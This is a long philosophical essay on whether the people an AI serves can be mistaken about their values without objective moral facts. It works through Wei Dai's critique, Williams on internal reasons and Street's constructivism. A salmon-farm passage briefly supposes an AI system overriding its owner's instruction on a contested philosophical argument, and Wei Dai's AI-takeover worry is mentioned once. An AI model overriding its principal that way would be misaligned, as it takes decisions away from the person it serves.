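# How the people an AI serves can be philosophically mistaken when there are no objective answers

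## What it means to be mistaken without objective answers

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies the nature of values and moral judgments. While ethics covers questions such as whether stealing is wrong, metaethics covers what kind of claim that is and what, if anything, could make it true. Realists think some value judgments are true because of facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks or feels, and anti-realists deny that such facts exist. Philosophers have not settled the dispute, and most people manage without taking a side.

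The dispute matters in practice when machines act for people. An AI system's principal is the person or group it acts for, whose instructions or values it has to serve. A principal can be one user, a company or, in discussions of very powerful future systems, humanity as a whole. *Reminder*, a 2025 post on the online forum LessWrong, asks what morality a principal in charge of an AI should adopt and leaves the question open. A realist can reply that the principal might adopt the wrong one, but it is less obvious what an anti-realist can reply.

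### The inference from anti-realism

One possible reply is that there is nothing for the principal to get wrong. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and his writing on AI safety, described this line of thought in order to reject it. He did so in a draft, *Metaethics and Metaphilosophy as AI Alignment's Central Philosophical Problems*, which he posted as a comment under *Reminder* in October 2025. The reasoning runs as follows:

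1. There are no objective answers to questions of value.
2. So principals cannot be wrong about their own values.
3. So an AI need only empower its principals, that is, keep them safe, gather resources for them and help them do what they want.

Wei Dai offers it as an example of a habit he sees in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. He thinks alignment researchers are more confident in their metaethical views than in their other philosophical views, and build those metaethical views into their plans.

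Wei Dai's main objection concerns empowerment. Researchers tend to picture a principal like themselves, who doubts their own values and is willing to examine them. Such a person may need only safety and time. But many people have no interest in careful philosophical inquiry, and their stated and revealed preferences can change in arbitrary ways through ordinary contact with others. He attributes much of this drift to competition for status, in which people begin competing over something through an accident of history and then exaggerate its importance. His example is filial piety in China, which became more extreme until people held up as a moral model someone who had cut off a piece of their own flesh to make a medicinal broth for a sick parent. Such a change feels like moral progress to those involved. If people like this gain enormous power, he argues, the universe may end up "optimized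 for essentially random values", which he considers as bad as a takeover by AI systems with alien goals.

This argument offers one historical illustration and does not establish how often values drift. An anti-realist can also reply that people whose values have changed now have new values, and nobody has made a mistake. Wei Dai responds that one cannot say what it means to help such people without a theory of what their real values are. That is a good reason to distrust simple empowerment, but it does not yet show what is wrong with the claim that principals cannot be mistaken.

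His second objection is that experts disagree so widely about metaethics that no one should base an important plan on a single view. He developed it in *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (November 2025), which compares confident metaethicists to amateurs who invent their own encryption and are surprised at how easily others break it. In the discussion below the post, he recommended designing safety schemes that turn out well whether realism or anti-realism is true. This is sensible advice, but it bears on how sure one should be that there are no objective answers. Someone who grants that there are none still has to ask whether the rest of the argument follows.

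AI systems might come to reason the same way as the researchers. In *A Conflict Between AI Alignment and Philosophical Competence* (December 2025), Wei Dai suggested that alignment training could push a system towards a strong form of anti-realism, because that view fits best with certainty that serving humans is right, or at least not wrong. He presented this as one plausible outcome and reported no experiment.

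### Five accounts of a moral judgment

Anti-realists replace objective facts with quite different things, and whether the inference works depends on the replacement. Suppose Mary, a shop owner, judges that her cashier did wrong by taking £20 from the till.

For a realist, Mary's judgment is true or false in much the same way as a judgment about chemistry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* compares two facts about a diamond. It consists of carbon whatever people believe, and everyone could be wrong about that. Its price of $1,000 depends on people, and would be different if they all valued it differently. Realists think wrongness is like the diamond's composition, so Mary and everyone she knows could be mistaken about the cashier.

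Subjectivists think that what is valuable for a person depends on that person's own attitudes. In the simplest version, which some philosophers think is the only view properly called subjectivism, when Mary calls an act wrong she merely reports that she disapproves of it. She could then be wrong only by misreading her own feelings, and the inference seems to rely on this version. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no professional philosopher thinks that morality is whatever happens to suit a person, like a favourite flavour of ice cream. More careful subjectivists appeal to Mary's idealized attitudes, meaning what she would disapprove of if she knew all the facts and had thought the matter through. She is mistaken where her actual attitudes differ from these. One drawback is that Mary and the cashier may have different idealized attitudes, so the same act could be wrong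 relative to her and right relative to him. Another is that the more the idealized Mary differs from the real one, the harder it is to explain why the real one should care about her opinion.

Constructivists test one value judgment against others. Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* quotes the philosopher Sharon Street's definition, on which something is a reason for a person if the judgment that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgments about reasons. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) start from a related formula of Street's, on which a normative claim is true if it follows from the practical point of view. If Mary also believes that people may take back what others owe them, and that she owes the cashier a week's wages, her verdict on the £20 may be mistaken by the standard of her own other judgments, even though she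 feels it strongly. Guardo classes Street's view as subjectivist because everything depends on what the person in fact values. Not every constructivist fits that label, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* calls the relation between constructivist theories and the traditional categories problematic.

Expressivists think that Mary is not describing anything. A. J. Ayer, an early expressivist, held that calling stealing money wrong is like saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval, which is neither true nor false. The inference looks safest here, and Wei Dai himself accepts it. In the discussion under *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, he wrote that if noncognitivism, the wider family that includes expressivism, is true, then humans cannot be wrong about their values. This concedes too much. Later expressivists want to keep the ordinary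 thought "I might be mistaken", as Bex-Priestley (2018) explains in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, and the best-known account of it is Simon Blackburn's. Blackburn admires such things as information, sensitivity, imagination and coherence. He knows that people who lack them form bad opinions, and it would be smug to exempt himself. On this account, when Mary doubts her verdict, she suspects that her disapproval would not last if she improved in these respects. Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, says that people often first object that such theories leave us unable to be wrong about morality, but he finds this objection surprisingly hard to substantiate. He thinks it succeeds only for attitudes that would survive every improvement, a limit that matters for coherent people with repugnant aims.

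Error theorists, the most famous of whom is J. L. Mackie, agree with realists that Mary means to state a fact. They think she fails because the world contains no property of wrongness, and they regard moral claims much as an atheist regards claims about God. If they are right, the absence of objective values makes mistakes more common, because everyone who sincerely calls an act wrong says something untrue. This would not make the cashier's act permissible, since error theorists reject that moral claim too. Mary would still have aims, such as keeping good staff and not losing money. Many who doubt objective values think that reasons for action depend on such aims, and she can certainly make choices that serve them badly.

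The premise that there are no objective answers supports the conclusion that the people an AI serves cannot be mistaken only when combined with a very simple theory of value. On most versions of the premise that philosophers defend, what a person now thinks can differ from what would count as correct for that person, though philosophers disagree about how to measure the difference.

### Three things a person may lack

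Three different situations look like not knowing what to want. Suppose Mary tells an AI assistant to write the cashier a dismissal letter.

Mary may lack a fact about the world. Perhaps her manager told the cashier to take the £20 as an advance on wages. Mary wants to dismiss a thief, but the cashier isn't one. She can see that the letter is a mistake without changing her values.

She may instead not know what her own values imply. Last year she forgave another employee who had done the same thing, and she believes that like cases deserve like treatment. If the two cases do not differ in any way she cares about, she cannot consistently endorse the dismissal, last year's leniency and the principle. This is true whether or not she has noticed, and a friend or an AI could show it to her. The conflict alone does not determine which of the three she should give up, but her other values may.

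Mary may also not have decided yet how to weigh two of her values. She cares about loyalty to her staff and about having rules that apply without exception. She knows every relevant fact and has followed each value to its consequences, but nothing about her determines how much weight each should have. An adviser who told her the correct weights would be inventing them, so Mary has to decide for herself.

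Someone who accepts the inference can allow that people lack facts, but underestimates the harm this can do. They expect a person with more resources and a capable assistant to find out the truth soon, which is often right. But if a false belief shapes the request itself, an assistant that does what it is told will deliver something the principal does not want. The harm is more serious if the principal is powerful enough to do permanent damage before anyone corrects the belief.

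Mary's own belief that like cases deserve like treatment is a standard, and she can fall short of it even if there is no objective fact about theft. Some people infer that there is no standard at all because there is none independent of the principal. They then treat every remaining question about values as a free choice, and overlook implications of the principal's beliefs that the principal has not noticed.

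A defender might answer that empowerment solves this problem too, because people who are safe and well informed will think their values through. But as Wei Dai points out, some people don't want to. The answer also assumes that thinking things through usually helps, which some anti-realists doubt. Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays on metaethics and calls himself an anti-realist, replied to the draft under *Reminder* that giving people their own aligned AI for personal reflection would probably go badly. He thinks reflection need not have one correct endpoint, but that there are certainly bad ways to do it. He describes morality as "real but under-defined", and contrasts this with an "anything goes" anti-realism under which even a 14-year-old who adopts Ayn Rand's philosophy after reading one book can't be making a philosophical mistake. Gloor and Wei Dai disagree about where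 to draw the line between an unknown answer and an unmade decision, but they agree that the inference is wrong.

### Questions outside ethics

Anti-realism about ethics is a view about values. It does not entail that questions of logic, probability or rational choice lack answers. Wei Dai sets out the options in an earlier post, *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, which can be paraphrased like this:

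1. There are facts about what everyone should value, and most intelligent beings end up with similar preferences because of them.
2. There are such facts, and most intelligent beings can discover them, but the facts only partly govern what these beings do.
3. There are no such facts, but there are facts about how to turn emotions, drives and circular preferences into proper preferences.
4. There are no facts of that sort either, but each person's reflection settles on one result, which the person can reasonably call their real values.
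5. Reflection does not settle. Its result may depend on a cup of coffee or on the order in which a person meets the arguments. There are still facts about what is rational.
6. There are no normative facts at all, including facts about what is rational.

Giving up objective values means rejecting only the first two positions. Three of the remaining four still hold that there are facts about rationality, and some leave more room for error than one might expect. For example, if there are facts about how to form preferences, a person could reflect until their values were stable and still have formed them wrongly. Wei Dai confirmed this reading when a commenter asked, and spoke of values that would be "wrong values for them".

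The last position deserves to be taken seriously. Wei Dai illustrates it by suggesting that perhaps no decision theory, meaning a general account of how to choose, does better than every other in every situation, and that there may be no agreed way to say which is best overall. Even then, some questions would still have answers. A person who denied that anyone ought to avoid contradictions could still work out whether two statements contradict each other, or whether a set of probabilities adds up to more than one. Scepticism about reasons for action also doesn't automatically extend to reasons for belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can think all reasons for action depend on our ends without obviously being committed to the same view of reasons for belief. An anti-realist may extend the view that far, but needs a further argument.

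A principal can therefore be mistaken in a number of ways even if there are no facts about what everyone should value:

- false belief, where a person wants something because of an error about the world
- misjudged priorities, where a person gives one value a weight that their other values do not support
- inconsistency, where a person's preferences or principles cannot all stand together
- confused concepts, where a person asks for something in terms that do not pick out one clear thing
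- errors in decision theory and in anthropics, the study of how to reason from the fact that one exists as an observer at a particular place or time
- faulty reflection, where the method a person uses to correct their values leads them astray

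## A man who takes petrol for gin: wants that rest on false beliefs

A man wants a gin and tonic. He believes the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. Does he have a reason to mix the stuff with tonic and drink it? The British moral philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) asked this in *Internal and external reasons* (1979), one of the most widely discussed essays on how people's reasons depend on what they want.

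Williams found it natural to say that the man has no reason to drink the petrol, although he thinks he has. Yet if the man drinks it, his wish for gin explains why. Many philosophers now distinguish two senses of "reason". A normative reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, counts in favour of an action, while a motivating reason is one for which someone acts. The man acts for a motivating reason, but nothing he cares about counts in favour of drinking petrol.

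The man need not be stupid or careless. If the label on the bottle reads "gin", drinking from it is sensible. Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, distinguishes acting rationally from having a reason to act. Whether someone acts rationally depends on the information they have or could reasonably be expected to get, but whether they have a reason does not. This is why people say afterwards that they had a reason all along and could not have known it. A principal can therefore be rational and still be mistaken about what to ask for.

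### Williams's four propositions

Williams called everything that moves a person their "subjective motivational set". It contains desires, but also loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and dispositions to value things, and none of these has to be selfish. An internal reason is one that a person has only because of something in this set. In paraphrase, Williams held that:

1. A person has an internal reason to do something only if their motivational set contains a suitable element.
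2. An element of the set gives no reason for an act if the element depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong to think that the act would help satisfy it.
3. People can believe they have an internal reason when they have none, and can have one without knowing it.
4. People can discover their internal reasons by deliberating.

The second proposition covers two kinds of dependence on false belief because there are two ways to describe what the man wants. On the first description, he wants to drink what is in this bottle. He wants that only because he falsely believes it is gin, so he will stop wanting it when he smells the petrol. On the second, he wants to drink gin, and his mistake is to think that drinking from this bottle would satisfy that want. The want itself involves no mistake, and he will still have it after he has put the bottle down.

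Both descriptions are accurate, but they would lead a waiter to do different things. A waiter who attends only to the man's want for the bottle's contents will bring him petrol and tonic. One who attends to his want for gin will refuse the request and look for another bottle, which serves the man's wants better.

The man also already has a reason not to drink, though he doesn't know about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) explains that this is an internal reason, because he would be motivated not to drink if he realised what was in the bottle. Williams thought the unknown fact must be fairly close to what the person is doing. If it is remote, we say only that the person would have a reason if they knew it.

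People can also be unaware of part of their own motivational set. Williams was more cautious about these cases, because an unconscious desire gives a reason for an act only if the act is a sensible response to it. If someone keeps washing their hands out of buried guilt, the washing may symbolize getting rid of the guilt without helping to do so, in which case the guilt explains the washing but gives no reason for it.

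### What counts as deliberation

Williams thought deliberation involved much more than finding means to fixed ends, so on his view people can be wrong about much more than what is in a bottle. A person can look for the cheapest or most pleasant way to get something, guided partly by their other wants. They can fit two aims together by pursuing one after the other. When two aims can't be reconciled, they can ask which matters more to them, and Williams stressed that this doesn't require measuring both in a common unit. They can also work out what would count as achieving a vague aim. For example, someone who wants an entertaining evening has to decide what would make it entertaining, and they can't settle that just by knowing what causes what.

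Deliberation can give people wants they did not have before. In *Properly Proleptic Blame*, Bagley (2017) gives the example of someone who has no wish to take up bird-watching but would find it worthwhile if they paid more attention to what it involves and how it would fit with their other interests. On Williams's account, this person may already have a reason to take it up.

Deliberation can also remove wants, for example through imagination. Williams described a person who favours some development because they have not imagined clearly what it would be like. Once they get a more concrete sense of it, by thinking alone or listening to others, they no longer want it. He thought this was important in politics as well as in private life.

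Such a person was sometimes plainly in error, though this isn't obvious in every case. A couple who want to move to a remote island may have pictured only the summer evenings. If they then picture January, with the ferry cancelled and the shop closed, they correct a false expectation about the life they wanted, and their case is much like the gin drinker's.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a harder case in *On the limits of idealized values*. Denny knows that giving $10,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation would, on average, save several lives, but he is inclined to buy a grand piano instead. If he imagined more vividly what saving these lives means, or saw it for himself, he would want to donate. Denny has no false belief about malaria or pianos. Carlsmith asks why Denny's more vivid state should have authority over his present one, and thinks the facts about the world don't settle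 this.

Vividness is not reliable in general. Someone who pictures a plane crash in detail may lose the wish to fly without learning anything about the risk. Denny could also picture himself playing every evening for thirty years, and that might strengthen his wish to buy the piano. So failing to imagine an outcome is an error if the person wants the outcome for what it would be like and has got that wrong. Denny's failure is an error only if it conflicts with something he himself accepts, for example that people he can't see deserve as much of his attention as those he can.

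### Alfred and the robot puppy

A false belief can also shape what a person cares about deeply. Carlsmith's Alfred wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy. But Doggo is actually a simple robot with no consciousness that mischievous aliens built. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about Doggo in this way.

When Alfred takes Doggo to the park, he thinks he is making a conscious animal happy, but Doggo feels nothing. As with the gin, we can say either that his concern for Doggo's happiness rests on a false belief, or that he wants to make a conscious puppy happy and wrongly thinks a trip to the park will do it. Either way, his concern and the fact that Doggo feels nothing are enough to make him mistaken.

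The gin drinker will discover his mistake at the first sip, but Alfred may never discover his, because a well-made robot wags its tail exactly as he expects, and years of affection will make him more certain. Someone who checked whether Alfred's values were sincere, stable and consistent with one another would find nothing wrong, and would have to examine Doggo to discover the mistake.

The example depends on Carlsmith's stipulation that Alfred would stop caring if he learned the truth. Another owner might learn the truth and remain fond of the robot. That owner's wish to keep Doggo would not be a mistake, even though they had been wrong about what Doggo is. A want also isn't mistaken just because a false belief led to it. A woman who joined a choir because she wrongly believed a friend was in it may now love singing. A want rests on a false belief if the person would lose it on learning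 the truth, though people may be wrong about how they would react.

Carlsmith treats Alfred's mistake as instrumental, meaning that what Alfred does fails to serve an end he already has. Carlsmith lists eight cases in which people's attitudes seem to be in error, and thinks Alfred's is basically the only straightforward instrumental mistake among them. He also suspects that defining value by idealized attitudes appeals to people partly because they confuse it with the simpler project of removing instrumental mistakes. So the clear answer in the petrol case is not evidence that people's other conflicts and doubts have equally clear answers.

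### From an instruction back to a philosophical belief

The beliefs that support a want can form a long chain. Suppose Ruth owns a salmon farm and has an AI system that runs it. She tells the system to choose the cheapest way of killing the fish and to ignore how long it takes. Ruth is not cruel. She has always thought it wrong to cause suffering for the sake of a small saving. If someone asked her to explain the instruction, and kept asking, she would give these beliefs in turn:

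1. The method of killing makes no difference to anyone's welfare except that of her staff and customers.
2. This is because salmon cannot suffer.
3. They cannot suffer because they cannot think about their own mental states.
4. A creature suffers only if it can think about its own mental states.

Ruth could check the first belief only by checking the others. Whether salmon can think about their own mental states is a question for biologists and psychologists. The last belief is philosophical, since no measurement of a salmon would settle it. But it is about what suffering is and which creatures are capable of it, not about what is valuable, so an anti-realist about value can still think it false.

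Ruth could discover this without doing an experiment. She is sure that a newborn baby with an infected ear suffers, and she does not believe that newborns think about their own mental states. She cannot hold both views and keep her principle. If she gives up the principle, she loses her reason for thinking that salmon don't suffer. There may be some other reason why they cannot. But if they do suffer, her instruction goes against something she has cared about all along, just as the gin drinker's order does.

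Ruth could have given the same instruction because of a different philosophical belief. Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, argues that only conscious beings matter for their own sake, but that they can matter without being capable of pleasure or suffering. Someone who disagrees with him on the last point may agree about every creature's mental life and differ only on which part of it matters, which is a disagreement about value. If Ruth believed that salmon suffer but that only human suffering matters, correcting her beliefs about fish would not change her instruction, and anyone who thought her mistaken would have to find the mistake in her values. Many real views mix beliefs about mental life with beliefs about value, so a person who says "they're only fish" may not know which kind they hold.

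In *Carl Shulman on the moral status of current and future AI systems*, Shulman observes that the public and most philosophers dismiss the moral importance of any desires or other mental states that present AI systems may have. Where this attitude rests on a belief about what such systems can feel, it could be the reverse of Alfred's mistake.

Moore and Gottlieb, in *Alignment*, quote Gabriel and colleagues, who asked in 2024 whether an assistant should follow instructions "based on mistaken factual information" or whether it would do better to learn the user's preferences or values. The petrol case favours looking behind the instruction, but there the assistant can check the label and the man can smell the bottle. If Ruth's AI system looked behind her instruction, it would be relying on a contested philosophical argument that she might reject for good reasons. It could tell her about the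 newborn and let her decide. It would serve her badly by killing the fish as she asked without telling her the argument, and perhaps also by spending her money on a belief she had never accepted.

### The reason Owen Wingrave cannot reach

Ruth can discover a mistake in her instruction because she already cares about suffering. Williams's example of someone with no such starting point is Owen Wingrave, from a Henry James story that Benjamin Britten made into an opera. His family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers and family pride requires it. Owen hates everything about military life and what it means.

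If Owen hated the army because of a false rumour about it, he might have a reason to join without knowing it. In Williams's example, though, nothing Owen cares about would lead him to enlist, however well he thought it through. Even if his family learned this, they would still say there is a reason for him to join. They would mean an external reason, one that Owen is supposed to have whatever his motives are.

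Williams contrasted this with someone who needs medicine but convincingly denies any interest in being healthy. When we tell such a person that they have a reason to take it, we may be guessing that at some level they must want to be well. That claim is about an internal reason, and it may be true. But Williams accepted that the person has no internal reason to take the medicine if we are sure that they have no such wish, that no false belief explains the lack of it, and that they could not reach it by deliberating. He added that we very seldom know all this.

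Williams denied that there are any external reasons, meaning reasons a person has regardless of their motives. He started from the idea that a reason must be something a person could act on, so that it could explain what they do. An external reason could not by itself explain anything Owen does, because he would also need to be moved by it. Owen might be moved if he came to believe that family honour is a reason to enlist. But someone who believes that is already disposed to act for the sake of family honour, and therefore has an internal reason.

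So a defender of external reasons has to explain how Owen could get from his present state to that belief. A stirring speech might convert him, but the defender wants to say that Owen would be persuaded if he deliberated correctly. Williams replied that Owen has no motive from which such deliberation could start. If he had one, the reason would have been internal in the first place. Williams concluded that claims about external reasons are false, incoherent or a misleading way of saying something else. The Wingraves can complain that Owen is selfish, or say that they would be happier if he enlisted, but Williams called the suggestion that he is being irrational "bluff".

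Telling someone he has a reason that he doesn't have can still serve a purpose. *Internalism from the ethnographic stance* (Queloz 2024) describes an idea of Williams's, developed by Miranda Fricker, that people sometimes make such claims in the hope of making them true. If Owen wants his family's respect, hearing what they expect of him might give him a motive he lacked. He would then have a reason to enlist, but he would not have been mistaken before.

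### The externalist objection

Many philosophers think that Williams's view gives the wrong answer about wicked people. It seems to imply that a bank robber has no reason not to rob banks if staying honest would protect nothing he cares about. It may also attribute reasons to people who don't have them. In *The Reasons That Matter*, Finlay (2006) imagines Jill, who has a strong urge to ram the car that cut her off. Most people wouldn't say that her urge gives her a reason to do it, and Jill might not either.

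An internalist can point out that few robbers are so detached. Most want affection, admiration or a place in society, and could reason from those wants to honesty. Jill probably also wants to keep her licence. But this reply makes moral reasons depend on what people happen to care about, and externalists think that a robber who cared about none of these things would still have a reason to stop. An internalist can agree that robbery is wrong and that others should prevent it, and deny only that everyone has a reason to do what morality demands. To many people, that seems to give up most of what they meant by morality.

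The internalists' best reply is that externalists do not explain what makes something a reason. Finlay gives the example of Annie, who wants to jump off a cliff whenever she thinks of horses. Thinking of horses motivates her to jump, but it is obviously not a reason to. An internalist can explain this by pointing out that jumping serves nothing Annie cares about. An externalist holds that certain facts ought to guide her even if they have no connection with her concerns, and usually adds that nobody can explain this in other terms. Externalists answer that we understand time and possibility well enough without being able to define them in other terms, and that the same may be true of reasons. Finlay takes a middle position, that external reasons exist but do not matter to people whose concerns are unconnected to them.

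Externalists also complain that internalism makes moral thinking self-absorbed, since a person helping a stranger thinks about the stranger and not about their own motives. Queloz replies that internalism describes what makes it true that someone has a reason, not how they should deliberate. A person's reason to help can depend on their motives even when they are thinking only about the stranger.

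The dispute about external reasons remains open, but both sides agree that the man has no reason to drink the petrol. Externalists would count further cases as mistakes, such as Owen's, if family honour really were a reason to enlist. Williams's account therefore gives a minimum set of mistakes, those that people can make even if their own concerns are the only source of reasons.

### Does "sound deliberation" smuggle in objective standards?

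That minimum might contain more than it seems to. In a later essay, *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame*, Williams (1995) wrote that a person has a reason to do something only if they could conclude that they should do it "by a sound deliberative route" from their existing motivations. Someone has to decide what makes deliberation sound, and an anti-realist may wonder where that standard comes from.

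The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) lists several conditions that philosophers have proposed for sound deliberation, from having no relevant false beliefs, through vivid awareness and practical rationality, to ideal virtue. If deliberation had to be virtuous to be sound, the Wingraves would only need to claim that a virtuous Owen would enlist. Critics accuse Williams of choosing his condition to suit his conclusion. Finlay's *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* (2009) reports Christine Korsgaard's charge that Williams simply assumes that reason by itself gives no guidance about which motives to have. John McDowell objected that a person might need something like a conversion before they could see their reasons properly. Finlay thinks these critics have misread the argument. He reads Williams as analysing the belief that something is a reason, which is the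 belief that it would explain your acting if you deliberated soundly.

Williams included true beliefs and correct reasoning in sound deliberation, but not prudence or morality, because he held that every rational person who deliberates has a general interest in being correctly informed. Sobel, who shares his view that reasons come from a person's motives, finds this unconvincing. Williams demanded an argument from anyone who claimed that all rational people are committed to morality, but offered none for his own claim about information. Even if that claim were true, it would not show that sound deliberation requires true beliefs, just as a universal desire to look at great paintings would not show that sound deliberation requires looking at them.

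The petrol case needs a much weaker assumption. The man wants gin, not the belief that he is drinking gin, so petrol fails to satisfy his want even if he has no general interest in the truth. The standard is objective in the sense that the contents of the bottle do not depend on his opinion, but it applies to him only because of what he wants. If Alfred wanted only the pleasant feeling of looking after a puppy, Doggo would satisfy that want, and he would make no mistake in going to the park.

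Sobel does find a fault in the test itself, which also affects the gin drinker's case. The man has a good reason to smell the bottle, but a version of him who already knew it held petrol would not, because he would have nothing to find out. Sobel calls such reasons "fragile" because becoming fully informed destroys them. He therefore prefers to ask what the informed version would advise the actual man to do, rather than what he would be moved to do himself. This keeps the connection with the man's own concerns and gives the right answer, which is to smell the bottle first.

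The worry about hidden standards is more serious for the other things Williams counted as deliberation. He admitted that there are "no fixed boundaries" between rational thought, inspiration and conversion, and he thought a good theory should preserve this vagueness. Michael Smith hopes that fully informed people who resolved the conflicts among their desires would all come to want the same things. If so, the vagueness might do little harm. Richard Joyce replies that what they end up wanting depends on the desires they start with. Bagley argues that even one person may be able to reason soundly from their present attitudes to different conclusions about how much something matters. If sound deliberation could lead Denny to either the piano or the donation, he has to decide for himself, as Mary does with her loyalty and her rules.

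## A smoker who misjudges his own priorities: values that fail by other values

Alex smokes, and he knows what smoking does to people. He enjoys his cigarettes, but he also values his long-term health and has projects planned for his seventies. Unlike the man who mistook petrol for gin, he has no false belief about what he is holding. The constructivist Sharon Street thinks such a person can still be wrong, by the standard of his other values, about how much his health matters. Her argument comes from *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008), where she tries to explain all reasons, moral and otherwise, without appealing to values independent of the people who hold them.

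### Testing one judgment by the others

On Street's account, valuing something means judging that one has a reason to respond to it in some way, such as by pursuing or protecting it. A person's standpoint is the set of all these judgments, including those they have never put into words. We test a judgment by asking whether it follows from the others together with the facts about the world.

Sankaran (2014) explains in *Two Essays on Constructivism* that we leave the judgment under test out of the set we use to test it, and that no judgment is permanently exempt from testing. Street differs here from John Rawls, whose theory of justice starts from the idea that citizens are free and equal and does not test it. In *Aligning with the Good*, Mitchell-Yellin (2015) compares Street's procedure to Neurath's boat, which its sailors have to rebuild at sea. They can replace any plank, but they have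 to stand on the others while they do it.

Street uses a simple case to explain what it is to withstand scrutiny. Suppose Nora judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, and knows that flying is the only way to do it. Street thinks she could not also judge that she has no reason at all to board a plane, as long as she had all of this clearly in mind at once. If she said she did, she would not be making a judgment about reasons at all, even a bad one, just as someone who has no children is not a parent. In the same way, nobody can judge in full awareness that a fact both is and is not a reason to do something.

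Street therefore takes the rules of scrutiny to be part of what valuing is. If they were truths about how everyone ought to reason, regardless of what anyone thought, they would be the kind of independent norm she denies. She also cannot add a rule that only kind values count, because cruel people value things too, so that rule is not part of what valuing is.

People can make mistakes even under rules that nobody can break, because the rules exclude only conflicts that a person is fully aware of. If Nora doesn't know that flying is the only way, she can sincerely deny that she has any reason to fly. Street holds that her own values give her one anyway.

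*Constructivism about Reasons* concludes from this that Nora does have a reason to fly. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a philosophy seminar handout, challenges this step. If Nora judges that her brother has conclusive reason to get to Rome, she is committed to thinking that he has a reason to fly, but her judgment doesn't give him one. The meaning of "judging" doesn't explain why her judgments would give her reasons but not him, so something else must. This is a serious problem for a theory that is supposed to assume no values, but a less serious one for the claim that people can fall short of their own standards, which requires only that Nora's judgments commit her to something she denies.

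### Two organisms with one value each

A creature with only one value can't make this kind of error, because it has no other value for that one to fail by. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, retells Street's example of two very simple organisms, one that values only its own survival and one that values only its own death. Each comes across a plant without knowing that it is poisonous. The first has a reason not to eat it, and the second has a reason to eat it. If the plant were nutritious, these reasons would be reversed. Both organisms can therefore be wrong about what they have reason to do, which is the gin drinker's kind of mistake.

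However, the second organism makes no mistake in valuing death. We could call it a mistake only by testing it against another value, and the organism has no others. Most of us value life, but if we used that as the test, we would be applying our standpoint and not the organism's. Survival as a lone value is also neither correct nor incorrect, however natural it seems to us.

Street says that a lone value can't be tested against itself. Greif replies that a man who values his life because he values his life may be reasoning in a circle, but he clearly still values his life, so the ban on circular reasoning doesn't follow from what valuing is. Even if Greif is right, a lone value couldn't be mistaken, because a value tested against itself would always pass.

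Once an organism has several values, one of them can be mistaken by the standard of another. Suppose the organism that values survival comes to care about its young, and also judges that it should never take a risk for anything. If it cares enough about its young, that judgment may be mistaken by the standard of what it cares about.

### How Alex gets it wrong

Alex has many values, so each of them can be tested against the others. Street's account of the smoker's mistake, which Greif quotes, comes down to this:

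1. Alex takes himself to have strong reasons to accomplish certain projects in his seventies.
2. He needs good health to accomplish them.
3. His judgments about the projects therefore imply that his future health matters a great deal.
4. When he decides whether to smoke, he gives his future health less weight than that.
5. His judgment about how to trade present pleasure against future health therefore fails by the standard of his other judgments.

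In Street's words, he "may be underestimating how important his future health is to him".

The smoker can know all the facts and still misjudge his own priorities. Suppose his main project is to build a wooden boat and sail it along the coast with his granddaughter. He knows that smoking damages the lungs and that sailors need stamina. But when he reaches for a cigarette, he thinks of health as feeling well in old age, which he doesn't care much about, and forgets that he also needs it to sail. More information about smoking would not help him, because he needs to connect things he already believes.

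People can also make the opposite mistake. Someone who gives up every pleasure for their health, but has little wish for a long life and no plans that require one, may be overestimating how much their health matters to them. A smoker who loves smoking and doesn't care about old age may be making no mistake by his own standards. *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or the Guise of Caring* is about whether future pain gives such a person a reason to be careful now, even if he doesn't care about it now. Alex's case doesn't depend on the answer, because he already cares about his future.

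The pleasure of smoking gives Alex a reason to smoke, but a weaker one than he thinks. Mitchell (2023), in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, distinguishes logical contradictions from practical ones. Someone who judges that eating veal is unethical and also that it isn't, in exactly the same circumstances, holds a logical contradiction, and on Street's theory neither judgment gives them a reason. Someone who wants to protect the countryside and also to build affordable homes may face a practical one, because they can't fully do both, but each aim still gives them reasons. Alex's mistake is similar to that of Hermann, a voter Mitchell describes who deeply values both equality and liberty. Hermann may be right that he has a reason to vote for the party that promises more equality, yet fail to see that his own values give him a stronger reason to vote for its rival, which promises to protect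 individual rights.

### Which value comes first?

According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010), Street offers three ways to deal with a conflict between values. The person may already have a view, often implicit, about how to trade one value against the other. If not, the deeper judgment may prevail. Otherwise the person faces a real dilemma and may have to choose without any reason. Street is reluctant to accept many real dilemmas because she suspects that people often see one where they just lack knowledge.

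A deeper judgment, in her sense, is one that the person holds more strongly and that is closer to the centre of their web of judgments. In one of her examples, a woman judges that she has conclusive reason to eat the bowl of chili in front of her, and also conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. But the chili contains something she is fatally allergic to. The woman's wish for a long life is connected with far more of what she values, so it overrides her judgment about the chili.

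Greif argues that this priority does not follow from the nature of valuing. He imagines another smoker, Joe, whose judgments about health and smoking rule each other out. If Joe starts from the importance of his health, he concludes that he should stop smoking. If he starts from his enjoyment of smoking, he concludes that he doesn't need to live so long. Street thinks he should start from whichever judgment he holds more strongly, because it is more truly his. But if Joe starts from the weaker one, he is still valuing something, even if he may be thinking badly. And if valuing required starting from the strongest value, Joe would stop valuing when he broke that rule, rather than underestimating his health, so the mistake Street wants to explain could not happen.

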